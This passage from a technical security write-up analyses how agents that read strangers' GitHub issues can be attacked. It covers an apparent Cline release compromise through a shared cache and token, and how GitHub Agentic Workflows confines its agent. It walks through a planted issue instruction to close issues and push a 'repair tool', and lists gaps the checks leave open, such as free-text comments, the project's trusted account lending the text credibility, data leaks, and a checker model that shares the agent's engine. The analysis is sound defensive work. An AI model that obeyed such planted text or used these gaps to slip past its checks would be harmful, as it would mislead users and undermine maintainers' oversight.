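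Khan presumes that the intruder obtained the token by exploiting the flaw in the sorting job. The failed nightly jobs fit this explanation, although Khan could not confirm that the tampering began with a GitHub issue.

Cline removed the jobs in which a model read issues and proposed code changes, stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs, and eventually revoked the right token. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), npm publishing now relies on a record that ties each release to a GitHub Actions build. Likhith also found such records on legitimate releases from before the incident, which suggests that the old token still worked as a second way to publish.

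### Storage, credentials and later readers

Two components are separate only if they share no writable storage, no credentials and no later consumer of their output.

Shared storage can be a cache, a folder, or an agent's long-term memory. The direction of access matters because the sorting job could safely have read files that the release job had written, but should not have been able to write files that the release job would run. An attack through storage can also take effect later, because the sorting job can finish hours before the release job starts.

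When components share credentials, the weaker one is as valuable to an attacker as the stronger one. Cline used separate jobs for its nightly and main releases, but a token from either job could publish the main product. Khan recommended publishing the nightly version under a different name, with credentials that worked only for that name.

A later consumer is anyone or anything that acts on a component's output. Suppose a sorting model reads text from strangers and can only write a daily report. If a release manager's agent reads that report and publishes whatever it recommends, a stranger's text can still affect a release. A designer usually can't remove this link, because the report is meant to be used, so the report needs a restricted format or a reader with limited permissions.

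The map of permitted calls between agents, described earlier, therefore also needs to show which stores each component can write to and which components read each store. In the Cline incident, the path ran from the issue to the sorting model, the cache, the release job and then npm. Removing any one of these links would have blocked it.

Khan advised removing two of them. One measure was to take away the sorting model's ability to run commands and edit files, leaving it only what it needed to read reports and respond. The other was to build releases without the cache, which takes a few minutes longer but works even if an attacker fully controls the sorting model. Cline also suspended automated sorting until it could design a safer version.

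### GitHub Agentic Workflows: the agent asks and another job acts

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which entered public preview in June (GitHub, 2026), runs agents in this same setting. A project's maintainers describe a task, such as sorting issues or updating documentation, in ordinary language. A compiler turns the description into a series of jobs with fixed permissions.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse its legitimate channels. The agent therefore runs in a container with read-only access to the project, and a firewall limits which sites it can contact. The agent has no passwords or keys. Separate programs hold these and forward the agent's requests to the language model and to GitHub.

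This makes it harder to give the agent the compilers and many other tools it needs for programming. GitHub solves this by letting the agent read most of the machine's files but not change them, and by hiding the sensitive ones.

To change something on GitHub, the agent must write a request to a file. After the agent stops, other jobs check the file and carry out the permitted requests. The maintainers list the permitted kinds of request in advance, and this list is much like the table of requests in OpenSSH's monitor.

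### One comment, from request to publication

Suppose a stranger reports that a program crashes when it imports a file. The report also contains an instruction to close all other issues and to tell users to install a certain "repair tool". The maintainers have permitted only comments. GitHub's *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describe the steps that follow:

1. A preparatory job cleans the report. It disables mentions that would notify other users and removes links to sites that aren't on an approved list. The malicious instruction is ordinary English, so it remains.
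2. The agent reads the report and the relevant code. If it follows the instruction, it has no tool for closing issues. It can only request a comment, and the system saves the proposed text in a file.
3. A second model examines the file for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. It has no power to change the project. If it finds a threat, the run ends and nothing appears on GitHub.
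4. A job with permission to write on issues opens the file. Ordinary code checks that the request is for a comment, that there is only one, that it belongs on the issue that started the run, and that it contains no more than 50 links. The job then posts the comment.

The attempt to close other issues fails, however persuasive the instruction is. A comment that recommends installing the repair tool is a permitted kind of change, so it is posted unless the second model flags it.

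By default, the agent might not have seen the whole report. In public projects, a filter allows its GitHub tools to return only text written by the project's owners, members and collaborators. The filter provides strong protection, but maintainers who want an agent to investigate strangers' bug reports will usually have to relax it.

Maintainers can also permit more powerful changes:

| Kind of change | Default limit per run | What can happen next |
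|---|---|---|
| Comment on an issue | 1 | People and other agents may read it |
| Propose a change to the code | 1 | A reviewer decides whether to accept it |
| Merge a proposed change (experimental) | 1 | The project's code changes if it passes the policy checks |
| Start another workflow | 3 | That workflow runs with its own permissions |
| Assign an issue to GitHub's coding agent | 1 | A second agent starts work on the issue |

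The numerical limits stop an agent from flooding a project with comments, but a single harmful comment may be enough to cause damage. The agent can also use the actions in the last two rows to start other programs, which recreates the problem of requests between agents unless those programs are equally restricted.

### What the checks leave open

The agent that writes the comment has read the stranger's text, and the comment is free text. If the maintainers let the agent open new issues, each issue can be up to 65,000 characters long, while *Twin Agent* limits a hint to 100.

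A bad comment may also be more convincing than the original report because it comes from the project's own automated account. A user who would ignore a stranger's advice to install a repair tool might follow the same advice from the project. Another agent might follow it too if its filter treated that account as a trusted author, because the stranger's text would have gained a trusted label by passing through the first agent.

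An agent can also leak private data through a comment it is permitted to post. GitHub's software masks known passwords and keys in the output, but it can't recognize every sentence from a private document. The risk exists whenever an agent can read private projects and comment on a public one, even if it can't change any code. Maintainers can avoid this by letting agents that comment publicly read only public material.

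Only the second model examines the meaning of the text. It is far from an independent check because by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, with different instructions, and it also receives the agent's original prompt, which may include the stranger's text. Neither *Under the hood* nor *Security Architecture* reports an attack success rate or the share of tasks that agents complete, so the case for the design depends on its structure.

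The delay before any change takes effect also limits the agent. The agent can propose a repair, but it can't publish the proposal, read a reviewer's reply and revise the repair in the same run. It can do that in a later run, but it will then also read whatever strangers have added in the meantime.

### One checklist for both systems

| Question | Cline's sorting and release jobs | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
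|---|---|---|
| Who reads strangers' text? | The sorting model | The agent, subject to a filter on authors |
| Who acts? | The sorting model could run commands and write on issues, and the release job could publish | A separate job applies the permitted changes |
| What passes between them? | No intended messages, but altered files could pass through the cache | A file of requests, which code checks for kind, number and target, and which may contain free text |
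| What do they share? | A writable cache, while nightly and main releases shared publishing rights | The project and its later readers, and possibly a cache |

The cache in the last row matters because a job that can only read a project's code may still be able to write to its cache. Cline's sorting job could not change the code either. In the sequence that *Security Architecture* sets out, the agent's job saves a cache before the second model has checked anything. The danger depends on which other jobs load the cache and what they do with the files. Maintainers who publish software from the same project should build their releases without any cache that the agent's job can write to.
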